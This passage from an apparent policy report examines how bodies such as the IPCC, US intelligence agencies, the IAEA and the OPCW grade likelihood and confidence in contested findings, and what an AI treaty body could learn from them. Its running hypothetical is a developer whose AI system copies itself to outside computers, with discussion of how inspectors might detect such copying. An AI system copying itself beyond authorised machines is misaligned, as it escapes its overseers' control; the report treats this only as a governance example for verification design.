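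In both cities, lowering the term by one step would have restored the term from the 2001 report, which used "likely" for the human cause of warming and "high confidence" for its impacts. Readers would have concluded that the evidence had hardly improved in six years. A treaty body that updates a finding after new evidence should expect the same pressure to keep the old term.

### Confidence terms as diplomatic tools

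Calibrated language can give delegates more to argue about. In *Uncertainty*, O'Reilly (2022) argues that governments sometimes use it cynically, to delay approval or to cast doubt on findings that are hard to quantify. At the IPCC's 2021 session on physical science, Saudi Arabia repeatedly asked for calibrated terms and numbers. It objected to "unequivocally" in a statement about human influence on warming, and accepted the word only after the statement referred to the atmosphere, ocean and land instead of the "climate system". It also complained that "dominant" was not IPCC-calibrated language.

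Germany made the opposite request, asking why the authors called it "virtually certain" that land would keep warming more than the ocean instead of stating it as fact. The authors replied that natural variability could hide the difference for a while. Both governments were asking legitimate questions about wording, and this tactic is hard to forbid because a chair can't easily tell whether a delegate wants precision or wants the session to run out of time.

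O'Reilly also suggests that authors use more confidence terms partly because they expect governments to ask for them. They may also leave out findings that they expect governments to dispute. Expecting objections can also help authors defend their findings. *Changing climate change* reports that, before a 2013 dispute over how much carbon dioxide people can emit in total while staying within a given temperature limit, the authors had heard that some governments would object and had prepared the chapter's text for this. The disputed part was reportedly the last in the summary to pass. A detailed traceable account would similarly help protect breach investigators against objections.

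Famous disputes are a poor guide to how often governments change graded terms. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared drafts with final texts for eight summaries and classified every change to the 2014 summary on impacts. That summary's authors made 598 of the 886 changes before the approval session with governments, and the other 288 were made during the session. About 6% of the purposes behind the session's changes concerned how strongly to qualify a statement. Explanation, examples and relevance to policy were each more common. Several of the researchers had worked on that summary, which helped them identify the reasons for changes but gave them an interest in showing that the process works.

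All eight summaries grew, by 17–53%, but some of the most politically sensitive material was shortened or removed. In 2014 governments removed three figures that grouped countries' emissions by region or income, and the text on international cooperation lost 66% of its words. If governments won't approve a chart that puts them in a group of high emitters, they are unlikely to approve a finding that one of them, or a company it protects, broke a treaty.

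### The case for negotiation

Governments find it harder to disown a text they have approved. In 2009 the IPCC's chair told a UN summit that the governments present had "full ownership" of the 2007 report. Yvo de Boer, then the UN's top climate official, defended the Brussels changes on the same grounds. He said some countries would have rejected the scientists' original wording, but "in exchange the countries are bound to this".

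Some evidence supports this claim. A participant in Brussels told Reuters that the United States was trying to tone down some passages. Later that month the US Climate Change Science Program, a government body, quoted the disputed sentence about natural systems and described the summary as the consensus view of governments. Negotiation can also make a text more careful. For example, a draft warning about 20–30% of all species became one about 20–30% of the species that scientists had assessed.

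But governments can approve a report without fully committing to its findings. After governments approved a 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the Trump administration had the minutes record that approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement of all of the findings". At a climate conference that year, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed "welcoming" the report.

Accepting vaguer wording in exchange for a government's approval is an even worse bargain when the finding is an accusation. The approval is valuable only if the finding still contains the accusation. A government that accepts a vague sentence about its developer has not accepted that the developer broke a rule, and can later point that out.

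### Four ways to approve a breach finding

Suppose investigators in the invented self-copying case use the US directive's scale to submit the finding "It is likely (65%) that the developer breached the treaty". The next term down on that scale is "roughly even chance", and the next term up is "very likely". The IPCC approves summaries only by consensus, so its record is direct evidence for only one of the four methods below.

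| Method | How the term could fall | How the term could rise |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus of all governments | The accused government holds out | The accuser holds out, but the accused can block it |
| Consensus without the accused | An ally of the accused holds out | The accuser holds out and the others give in |
| Majority vote | Enough governments prefer a weaker term | Enough governments prefer a stronger term |
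| Experts alone | Investigators soften it to avoid trouble | Investigators overstate their case |

Requiring the consensus of all governments gives the accused government a veto. If the investigators refused "roughly even chance", as the authors in Paris refused "likely", the accused would next demand that the finding have no likelihood term, or that the body delete the sentence. A deadlock suits the accused much better than the accuser. The treaty could remove the benefit of delay by requiring the body to publish the investigators' original wording, with the objection attached, if talks fail.

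Excluding the accused government from approving the wording removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but its allies would still take part, and so may the accuser, which wants "very likely". The fairest version would exclude both the accused and the accuser and let each submit written comments. Even then, other governments with AI developers might prefer a weak finding, because the next case could concern them. The accused would also find it easier to reject a text it had no part in approving.

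**A majority vote**, which the nuclear agency's board can use, prevents any one government from blocking the finding, but it lets a coalition change the term without new evidence. Suppose that in a council of 35 governments, 12 prefer "very likely", 10 prefer "likely" and 13 prefer "roughly even chance". In a head-to-head vote, "likely" would beat "very likely" by 23 to 12 and "roughly even chance" by 22 to 13. But if five of the governments that prefer "likely" switched to "roughly even chance", perhaps in return for a trade concession, that term would beat "likely" by 18 to 17. The published term would then reflect diplomatic support rather than the probability of a breach.

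**Publication by experts alone** gives governments the fewest chances to change a term, and the Brussels chapter shows that authors can preserve a judgment that the summary has lost. Governments could still influence the investigators through appointments and funding, or by making clear in advance which findings would cause trouble. If the investigators softened a finding before sharing a draft, nobody else would see the original wording, so they should each record their own estimate before discussing the case, as the IPCC's guidance suggests for its authors.

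Under any of these methods, printing the number makes it harder to change the term unnoticed. "Roughly even chance (65%)" would contradict the published scale, so a delegation would have to dispute the number, most easily by disputing one of the elements. If it persuaded the investigators to lower the probability that nobody authorised the copying from 0.80 to 0.67, the total would fall to 0.54 (0.95 × 0.85 × 0.67), which is a "roughly even chance". An accuser would find it harder to move the term up, because even complete certainty about both the copying and the attribution would raise the total only to 0.80, the boundary of "very likely".

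It seems best for experts alone to publish the finding, because that leaves the fewest people with both a motive and the power to change the term. Governments could still have some of the ownership de Boer wanted if they negotiated the likelihood scale, the definitions of the confidence levels and the method for appointing investigators when they wrote the treaty. No government would know at that stage whether it would be the first accused or the first accuser, so each would have less reason to bias the rules. During a case, each government could publish a reply alongside the finding but could not edit the finding.

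## The 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iran's nuclear weapons work

The US intelligence agencies' 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear weapons work is one of the closest precedents for a graded breach finding, because the agencies publicly judged whether a named state had done something it had promised not to do. Experts alone wrote the estimate, with no foreign government bargaining over the wording, and the agencies published definitions of their terms with it. Many readers still misunderstood it within hours of its release on 3 December 2007.

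In 2005 US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. A new draft in June 2007 reached much the same conclusion, according to a case study for the CIA, *The 2007 NIE on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* (Treverton, 2013). New intelligence then arrived, and because the agencies had been badly wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2002, they delayed the estimate to check, among other things, whether Iran had planted the information. The full text ran to 140 pages with about 1,500 source notes, but the public saw only a short summary, the key judgments.

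### The main judgments

The key judgments appear in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Iran* (2007). These are the ones that matter most here:

| Judgment | Confidence level |
|---|---|
| Until autumn 2003, Iranian military bodies were working to develop nuclear weapons | High |
| Iran halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003 | High |
| The halt lasted at least several years | High |
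| The halt covered the entire programme | Moderate, for two of the bodies involved |
| Iran had not restarted the programme by mid-2007 | Moderate |
| Iran was at least keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons | Moderate to high |
| Iran currently intended to develop them | None ("we do not know") |

The Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates such estimates, had only moderate confidence that the whole programme had stopped. They cited gaps in the intelligence. The word "only" in the summary implies that the other agencies were more confident, but the summary doesn't give their confidence level.

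The agencies together had moderate confidence that Iran would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon sometime between 2010 and 2015, but the State Department's intelligence bureau thought this was unlikely before 2013. The estimate printed both disagreements next to the judgments they concerned, so readers could see which claims the agencies disputed. A treaty body whose investigators disagree could do the same instead of searching for a weaker term that everyone accepts.

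### The box of definitions

A full page headed "What We Mean When We Say" came before the key judgments. According to the paper released by ODNI, this page was among the first attempts to meet a 2004 law requiring intelligence products to express uncertainty properly. The page warned that the judgments were "not facts, proof, or knowledge", and it distinguished likelihood from confidence.

The box showed likelihood as a line of seven terms, from "remote" to "almost certainly", without numbers. "Might" meant the agencies could not assess the odds. "We cannot rule out" meant something was unlikely but serious enough to mention.

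For confidence, the box had three levels:

- **High** generally meant that the information was of high quality, or that the question allowed a solid judgment. Such a judgment could still be wrong.
- **Moderate** meant that the information was credible and plausible, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher level.
- **Low** meant that the information was questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated, or that the agencies had serious concerns about the sources.

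These definitions are reasonable, and clearer than anything in the directive that now governs US analysts, but the agencies used no likelihood term in any of the judgments in the table. In the critique *Looking at the Fine Print*, Wheaton, a professor of intelligence studies, argues that a confidence level makes sense only when it qualifies a likelihood. If the agencies were certain that Iranian military bodies had worked on a weapon, they had no reason to write "we assess", and if they were not, they should have written something like "it is virtually certain that" they had. Wheaton tried reading "confidence" as sureness, as likelihood and as a margin of error, but none of these fitted the way the agencies had used the word.

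Wheaton also cites a student's thesis that compared forty years of estimates with what later happened. About 75% of judgments with likelihood terms were accurate, compared with about 50% of those worded as certainties. Wheaton gave the figures from memory, and analysts may use the two styles for different kinds of questions, so this is only weak evidence that leaving out the likelihood term makes judgments less accurate.

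### The footnote

The estimate's first key judgment, made "with high confidence", was that Iran had "halted its nuclear weapons program" in autumn 2003. A footnote defined "program" as weapon design, weaponisation (turning nuclear material into a usable weapon) and covert uranium conversion and enrichment work. The definition excluded Iran's declared civil work on conversion and enrichment.

That exclusion covered the activity that worried other governments most, uranium enrichment, which can produce reactor fuel or, if taken further, material for a bomb. Iran had resumed its declared enrichment in January 2006 and installed many more centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, during 2007. The UN Security Council had demanded that it stop enriching and imposed sanctions when it didn't. At the White House briefing on the day of the release, national security adviser Stephen Hadley called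 weapons-grade uranium "the long pole in the tent", meaning the hardest part of making a bomb (The American Presidency Project's *Press Briefing by National Security Advisor Stephen Hadley* (2007)).

Officials later explained that a nuclear weapons capability has three parts. On their account, the position in late 2007 was roughly as follows:

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Material for a bomb | Declared enrichment continuing, covert work probably halted |
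| Missiles to deliver it | Development continuing |
| Warhead design and construction | Halted in 2003 |

The key judgments contained no such table and did not discuss missiles. A reader who skipped the footnote would naturally have taken "nuclear weapons program" to mean all three parts.

The footnote also created a problem that drew much less attention. Its definition included covert enrichment, so the opening sentence covered that too. But further down, the agencies judged that the covert conversion and enrichment efforts "probably were halted" and "probably had not been restarted" by mid-2007. A whole programme can't be more likely to have stopped than one of its parts, so if the agencies had put a likelihood term in the opening sentence, it could have been no stronger than "probably".

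### How people read the opening sentence

Senator Byron Dorgan told the Senate the next day that Iran had "abandoned" its nuclear weapons programme four years earlier, according to the Congressional Record's *National Intelligence Estimate* (2007). The agencies had reported a halt, which can be temporary, and in the same sentence judged that Iran was keeping its options open. The Los Angeles Times headline *Iran’s nuclear ambitions on hold, U.S. agencies conclude* referred to ambitions, although the agencies had written that they did not know what Iran intended. Ten weeks later, Horovitz (2008) wrote in *Editor’s Notes* that the estimate had "essentially cleared Iran of pursuing a nuclear bomb".

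Officials themselves had trouble with the definition, so newspaper readers had little chance of following it. Hadley went through the footnote for reporters, and Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, read it to a Senate committee in February, but both left out the clause that excluded declared enrichment. McConnell first told senators that Iran had halted warhead work and a covert effort to make bomb material, but later said that it had halted only weapons design (Iran Watch's *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Hearing* (2008)).

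President George W. Bush told reporters on 4 December that the estimate was "a warning signal", because Iran could restart a programme it had once hidden. A reporter correctly objected that the rest of the world would see the halt as the main news (Public Papers of the Presidents' *The President's News Conference* (2007)). In January, Bush complained in Jerusalem that some people had read the estimate as a sign that Washington did not take the danger seriously, according to Iran Watch's *Joint Press Conference with Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Olmert and U.S. President* (2008).

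Iranian President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad declared victory at a televised rally (Ynetnews' *Iran declares victory after US atom report*), even though the estimate expressed high confidence that Iran had been secretly developing nuclear weapons until 2003. Iran's foreign minister welcomed the report, but a foreign ministry spokesman rejected the "baseless premise that Iran had a weapons program" (The Boston Globe's *The View from Iran*).

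The Israeli government disagreed openly. Defence Minister Ehud Barak accepted that Iran seemed to have halted its military programme in 2003, but said that "as far as we know it has probably since renewed it" (Christian Today's *Israel believes Iran restarted nuclear arms work*). He accepted a judgment in which the agencies had high confidence and rejected one in which they had only moderate confidence. The agencies had therefore graded the disputed claim as the weaker one, though few people discussed the dispute in those terms. Israeli alarm eased within about a week, according to an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, as it began to seem that American policy might not change.

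### Sanctions after the estimate

The US government had been asking the Security Council for a third round of sanctions, but Bush later wrote that momentum for them faded among the Europeans, Russians and Chinese. Senator Evan Bayh told McConnell that the estimate had made diplomacy "much more difficult", and pointed out that Russia had started delivering nuclear fuel to Iran almost immediately after it. McConnell replied that Iran had first accepted strict Russian controls on the fuel.

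European governments, however, continued to support sanctions. A senator at the same hearing said France's defence minister had publicly agreed with Israel that the programme had restarted. McConnell told the committee that the five permanent members of the Security Council and Germany had already agreed on new measures. The council adopted them in March 2008, with Britain and France in favour and only Indonesia abstaining.

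The estimate probably slowed and weakened the sanctions campaign somewhat, but nobody can say how much, since Russia and China were already reluctant. It may have had a larger effect on military plans. Goodman and Bowen (2008), in *Behind Iran’s nuclear weapons “halt”*, wrote that the high-confidence finding had removed any grounds for an attack "for the foreseeable future at least". It is striking that a footnoted term could so strongly influence a decision about war when the finding covered only part of Iran's nuclear work.

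### What the authors would change

The agencies never meant to publish the key judgments, and on 27 November their heads decided against it, in line with a policy McConnell had set the month before. Bush reversed that decision within days, because officials had based earlier public statements on the 2005 judgment and the White House expected the new one to leak. By then the agencies effectively could not reword the text, because Congress had the classified version and would have treated any change as manipulation.

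So the public got a text written for specialists. At a press meeting in January 2009, McConnell called this "my mistake" (Iran Watch's *Media Roundtable with National Intelligence Director Mike McConnell (Excerpts)* (2009)). He stood by the conclusions but would have begun with the three parts of a weapons programme and made clear that work on two of them was continuing. Thomas Fingar, who chaired the National Intelligence Council, gave much the same answer in an interview (Fingar and Bruno's *Fingar*). The judgments would have stayed the same, but the summary would have reminded readers that a bomb requires material Iran was still learning to make. Fingar had wanted policymakers to conclude that they did not have much time but seemed to have a diplomatic option, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Fingar on the 2007 Iran NIE* (2009).

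The order of the judgments also added to the trouble. The agency heads put the halt first because it was the biggest change since 2005, and analysts had to highlight changed assessments under their new standards. That order suits readers who remember the previous estimate, but everyone else reads the first sentence as the overall answer. Treverton thinks the summary should have opened with a prominent warning that it was not about Iran's civil programme.

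Hadley's more ambitious idea was a pie chart of everything the government would like to know, with each slice sized by importance. Warhead work would have had a smaller slice than enrichment, which would have corrected the emphasis. But somebody has to choose the sizes, and in an accusation of a breach that person would be deciding which parts of the rule matter most, so a plain list of the rule's elements is safer.

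McConnell and Fingar both preferred to keep such documents secret, but a treaty body that has to justify its findings can't do that. Secrecy might not have worked in 2007 either. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2007) noted that a public summary can protect the agencies against leaks, which people could misinterpret just as badly.

### What the nuclear inspectors found later

US intelligence chiefs repeated the main conclusions until at least January 2012, and Treverton reports that new information tended to confirm them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors had their own access to Iran, published two assessments that allow a partial check of those conclusions.

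In November 2011 the IAEA reported that Iran had carried out work relevant to a nuclear explosive device under a structured programme before the end of 2003. It also reported indications that some of this work had continued after 2003 and that some might still be going on. Its final assessment, in December 2015, found that the earlier work was a coordinated effort but had not advanced beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills. The IAEA also found that some activities had taken place after 2003, but it had no credible indications of any after 2009.

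The IAEA and the US agencies agreed about the years before 2003 and agreed that something important had ended that year. How their findings compare for later years depends on whether scattered activities outside a coordinated effort count as a programme. If they don't, the estimate was right that the programme had halted and had not restarted. If they do, "halted" was too strong, and the Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council were right to doubt that everything had stopped. The agencies had noted, with high confidence, that Iran was continuing commercial and conventional military research with some limited use for nuclear weapons.

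The IAEA's agreement provides less independent support than it appears to, because its 2011 report drew partly on intelligence supplied by member states. Some of the same information may have informed both the estimate and the report.

### What a binary verdict would have avoided

The worst drafting error was to put the definition of "nuclear weapons programme" in a footnote. Henry Kissinger, in a column reposted by the academic group SPME, objected that the footnote's complicated wording hid the fact that only one aspect of the weapons effort had stopped. A yes-or-no answer would not have prevented the error, because "Iran has no nuclear weapons programme" needs the same definition, and a drafter could have put that in a footnote too. Phillips (2008), in *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*, and other critics attacked the estimate for sounding too sweeping, and a flat "no" would have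 sounded even more so.

A binary verdict would have prevented readers from mistaking confidence for probability, simply because it would have contained neither. But it would also have hidden real doubt. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the agencies put the chance that warhead work had stopped in 2003 at 0.95. Suppose they put the chance that covert enrichment had stopped too at 0.75, the figure Kent gave for "probable", and the chance that neither had restarted by mid-2007 at 0.80, each conditional on the one before. The chance that the whole programme, as the footnote defined it, had stopped and stayed stopped would then be:

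0.95 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.57.

A reader who took "high confidence" to mean about 95% and applied it to the present would have been far too sure that Iran was doing no nuclear weapons work. A verdict of "no programme" would have misled that reader even more. If the estimate had printed a probability for each claim, the reader would have seen the mistake at once.

Many people also mistook a judgment about Iran's activity for one about its compliance. The key judgments did not rule on whether Iran was keeping its obligations. Iran could have stopped all work on warheads and still been defying the Security Council, because it was openly enriching uranium. A binary verdict could have helped here, since a body that rules on a breach has to name the rule. It could easily have found, without secret intelligence, that Iran had not obeyed the demand to suspend enrichment. But a yes-or-no answer on whether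 Iran was currently building a bomb would have seemed to clear Iran, just as the estimate did. The benefit would have come from naming the rule, which a graded finding can also do.

Investigators of a suspected AI treaty breach could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose a developer stops letting its system copy itself to outside computers but keeps training it to copy itself on the company's own machines. With a suitable footnote, the investigators could defend the sentence "We judge with high confidence that the developer halted its self-copying programme", but most readers would think it cleared the developer. The investigators should put everything that matters in the main text: "There is an 85% chance (very likely) that the developer stopped all copying to outside computers in March. It is still training the system to copy itself on its own machines. We have not assessed whether that training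 breaches the treaty."

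## How nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors grade their conclusions

The US estimate on Iran covered one country, whereas the IAEA assesses nearly every country every year and publishes a safeguards conclusion on whether each state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The agency has several standard conclusions of different strengths, none of which contains likelihood terms. The agreements a state has signed determine the strongest conclusion it can get. Chemical weapons investigators in Syria tried grading their evidence rather than their conclusions.

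### The ladder of safeguards conclusions

Most states have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which they declare all their nuclear material and let inspectors check it. Many also have an additional protocol in force, which gives the agency more information and access to more places.

| Agreements in force | Strongest conclusion available |
|---|---|
| Agreement on particular items (India, Israel and Pakistan) | Those items remained in peaceful use |
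| Voluntary offer (the five recognised nuclear-weapon states) | Material in the facilities the agency selected remained in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol | All nuclear material remained in peaceful use |

The agency calls the last of these the "broader conclusion". To draw it, inspectors must have found no indication that the state diverted declared material, and no indication of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. For 2025 the agency drew it for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others that had both agreements, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that inspectors worked in 191 states that year, so about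 four in ten received the broader conclusion. A state that receives a more limited conclusion is not under suspicion. The IAEA reported that in 2024, 61 states with both agreements received only the conclusion about declared material.

Sometimes the IAEA can draw no conclusion, or must withhold the broader one, for very different reasons. Some states with very little nuclear material still have an old version of a simplified agreement, which exempts them from giving the agency a first inventory and suspends most inspections. This leaves the agency without a sound basis for a conclusion. Nuclear Engineering International counted 15 such states in 2024. Ukraine does not receive the broader conclusion because the war keeps inspectors from some of its material, but the agency still drew the narrower one for 2025 and found no indication of proliferation. The agency could draw no conclusion about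 material at several facilities in Iran, which the European Union blames on Iran's lack of cooperation. A reader who saw only "no conclusion" might be as suspicious of a state with very little nuclear material as of Iran.

An AI treaty body would need a similar scale of conclusions. If its inspectors could examine only the data centres a developer had declared, they could conclude only that they found no unauthorised copying there. They would need wider powers to clear the developer altogether, since it might have rented computers elsewhere.

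### Significant quantities and detection rates

The IAEA doesn't publish a probability that a state is cheating. Probability enters earlier, when the agency plans its inspections, through four numbers:

- **Significant quantity:** roughly the amount of material from which someone could make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction.
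- **Detection time:** how soon inspectors should notice that a significant quantity is missing. The goal for highly enriched uranium is one month, according to the IAEA (2025).
- **Detection probability:** the chance that inspectors will notice if the material is missing. The agency's traditional inspection criteria set this at 90% where it wanted a high chance and 20% where a low one would do.
- **False-alarm probability:** the chance that a test points to missing material when nothing is missing, usually 5% or less.

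Suppose a store holds 200 containers, each with 5 kg of uranium-235. A state that wanted one significant quantity would have to empty five of them. Inspectors who open 74 containers at random have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the empty ones:

1 − (126/200 × 125/199 × 124/198 × 123/197 × 122/196) = 0.90.

Inspectors need to open only nine containers for a 20% chance of detecting diversion. In both cases, if every container they open is full, they report "no indication" of diversion.

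Those words are weaker than "no diversion", and how much weaker depends on the inspection. Suppose the inspectors began by giving diversion a probability of 10%, and that the false-alarm rate is 5%. After a clean result from the thorough inspection, the probability falls to about 1%:

(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.012.

After a clean result from the light inspection, the probability that something is missing is still 8.6%, barely lower than with no inspection. An alarm from the thorough inspection would raise it to about 67%. That leaves a one-in-three chance that nothing is missing, so it makes sense that inspectors follow up an alarm before accusing anyone.

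The calculation works because the inspectors know how many containers there should be. They have no such count for undeclared material, so they can't calculate a similar detection rate for the broader conclusion. That conclusion depends on judgment about many kinds of information, including the nearly 1,000 samples and more than 2,800 satellite images that the agency collected in 2025.

A treaty body that reports "no indication" of self-copying should therefore also publish the chance that its inspectors would have noticed a copy, since both the accuser and the accused would benefit from knowing it. For example, inspectors who reviewed a random tenth of the developer's transfer logs would have had about a 10% chance of finding a single unauthorised transfer.

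### The destroyed building in Syria

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) recounts that in June 2008 the director general told the agency's 35-state Board of Governors about an allegation that the building had been an unfinished nuclear reactor containing no nuclear material. Inspectors visited the site that month, but Syria had already cleared the ruins and put up another building. Syria allowed no second visit and said the original building had been a military installation with no nuclear purpose.

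The inspectors had three main kinds of evidence, and Syria responded to each. One IAEA report (2010) sets out the dispute over the uranium, and another (2010) gives the details of the purchases.

| Evidence | Syria's explanation | Agency's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Particles of processed natural uranium, of a type Syria had not declared | They came from the Israeli missiles | Low probability |
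| Purchases of graphite, barite and pumping equipment | They were for civilian use | They could support a reactor, and Syria's account of the barite did not fit other information |
| Features of the building and its surroundings | It was a non-nuclear military site | They resembled those of a reactor site |

In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. Director General Yukiya Amano called this "the best assessment of the agency", according to UN News' *Syria ‘very likely’ had an unreported nuclear plant, UN agency chief says* (2011). The agency didn't attach a number to the phrase, which would mean 80–95% on the US directive's scale and at least 90% on the IPCC's. The agency gave no assessment of three other locations possibly linked to the building, because it didn't have enough information (IAEA (2012)).

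The agency's second claim was that the rules required Syria to declare the building. Under the original rule, a state normally had to send design information at least 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. A state whose reactor was bombed well before that deadline might not have breached the rule. The revised rule, which bound Syria, requires the information as soon as the state decides to build. So the legal question was fairly clear, and nearly all the doubt was about what the building had been.

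On 9 June 2011 the Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in non-compliance and refer it to the UN Security Council. The resolution's preamble repeats the agency's conclusion that the building was "very likely a nuclear reactor" (IAEA (2011)). Its operative part, which contains the Board's decisions, treats Syria's undeclared construction of a reactor as fact.

This comes close to a two-stage finding, in which one body grades the facts and another decides yes or no under a published standard, but the Board had no such standard. Nobody could tell whether "likely" would have been enough, or whether the governments that abstained doubted the evidence or had other reasons. After the referral, the Security Council took no action against Syria over the reactor.

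The term "very likely" left room for innocent explanations, and Syria offered some to dispute the finding. The IAEA could answer this because it had already assessed the missile theory separately. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor* also quotes the IAEA as saying that Syria had been given "ample time" to cooperate and did not. Russia, which voted against the resolution along with China, argued instead that a building destroyed in 2007 could no longer threaten international peace, an objection that would apply even if the IAEA had been certain of its finding.

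Inspectors took samples at the three other locations in 2024, and in September 2025 the agency reported that samples from one location contained a significant number of processed natural uranium particles. Some were consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, a step towards reactor fuel. Syria's new government, which took over after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, said it had no information that could explain the particles. They make an undeclared nuclear programme more probable, and so strengthen the 2011 assessment, but they came from a different place and don't show what stood at Dair Alzour. An advantage of the agency's earlier finding that it was "unable to assess" the three locations is that it had nothing to retract when the samples came in.

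### Iran from 2025 to late 2026

The Board based its finding of non-compliance against Syria on something the state had probably built, and its finding against Iran mainly on a failure to cooperate, which is much easier to establish.

The IAEA had spent years asking Iran to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. The director general's comprehensive report of 31 May 2025, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, described undeclared material and activities, and Iran's limited cooperation in explaining them. The director general could not rule out that some nuclear material remained outside safeguards, and could not give an assurance that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* calls the case that Iran broke its safeguards obligations clear and compelling. It adds that most of this was already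 known, and that past violations don't show whether Iran intends to build a weapon.

On 12 June 2025 the Board voted by 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran's "many failures" to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. It also found that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion of nuclear material". This wording comes from Iran's safeguards agreement, which lets the Board act when inspectors can't verify that material is still in peaceful use, even if nobody can show that any has gone missing. The second finding is therefore not an accusation of diversion.

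Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in nine days later. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the agency agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran declared the agreement void in November. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026.

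The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) shows how little the agency could still verify by June. Before the first attacks, Iran had about 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. This material contained roughly 265 kg of uranium-235 (440.9 × 0.60), or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the material and estimated the rest from operating records. The agency now says it "cannot provide any information" on the size or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium stock, though it has said it believes more than 200 kg of the 60% material remains at one site.

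These are the agency's and the Board's answers to the main questions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did Iran fail to cooperate over undeclared sites? | Yes |
| Has Iran diverted declared material? | The agency can't verify that it hasn't |
| Does Iran have undeclared material? | Possibly, and the agency can't give assurance that it doesn't |
| Has Iran stopped enriching uranium? | The agency can't verify this |
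| Does Iran have a nuclear weapon? | The stockpile doesn't mean that it does, according to Director General Rafael Grossi |

Only the first answer is a verdict. The agency could have given likelihood terms for the others, but after so long without access the ranges would have been very wide. "Cannot verify" is too broad, because it applies both to a state that has moved its uranium to a secret bomb factory and to one whose uranium is buried under rubble.

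In 2025, the IAEA Board delayed reporting Iran to the Security Council to give the country time to change course, as the four Western sponsors explained in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). In June 2026, the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand full information and access (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*). On 9 September, it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the council. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* notes that the council is unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto any measure. Both countries voted against all three resolutions.

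Inspectors have not returned to Iran's bombed nuclear sites. In the quarter before the IAEA Board's November meeting, they inspected only the Bushehr power plant (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). So nobody has checked the highly enriched uranium for about eighteen months, although the goal is to detect a loss within one month. The IAEA is also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 but has never let it visit (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

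Before the war, Iran mainly disputed the evidence for these findings. In an official note, it complained that without "verifiable, authentic and technical evidence" the agency would reach only politically motivated conclusions. It was fair to demand such evidence for a finding that Iran had diverted material, but the demand does not address a finding that Iran failed to answer questions. Since the military attacks, Iran has mainly disputed who is to blame for the lack of access. Its envoy told the November meeting that holding Iran responsible reverses cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). A foreign ministry spokesman said the agency should have named the attacks as the main cause (Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026)).

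The second complaint has some merit. The attacks drove the inspectors out, and Iran says it can't discuss resuming inspections while the United States threatens more attacks. But the Board made its original finding a day before the first attack, and that finding concerned conduct going back to 2019. The four Western sponsors also say there is no technical obstacle to the inspectors' return.

A developer accused of breaching an AI treaty could make the same argument if a cyberattack had destroyed its logs. The treaty body should state separately what it can't verify, why it can't, and whether the developer caused the problem. Only the last can count against the developer.

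### Chemical weapons findings in Syria

Chemical weapons investigators in Syria had a harder task than nuclear inspectors, because they had to say who carried out particular attacks during a war. At first the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sent a fact-finding mission that determined only whether someone had used, or had likely used, a chemical weapon. In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a joint body with the OPCW to identify those responsible "to the greatest extent feasible". The body was not a court, as the Middle East website Al-Bab points out.

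The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism examined nine attacks from 2014 and 2015 in its first round of cases. It graded its evidence on three levels:

- **Overwhelming:** highly convincing evidence for a finding
- **Substantial:** very solid evidence
- **Sufficient:** credible and reliable evidence, enough to make a finding

In August 2016 the mechanism attributed two of the nine attacks to Syrian government forces and one to the Islamic State group, and that October it attributed a third to government forces. It did not attribute the other five. For the four it attributed, it described its information as "sufficient", the lowest grade.

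These grades are closer to confidence levels than to likelihood terms, since they describe the evidence. The investigators name a culprit only if the evidence meets at least the lowest grade. The definitions do little to distinguish "highly convincing" evidence from "very solid" evidence, and none of them indicates how probable it is that the named party was guilty.

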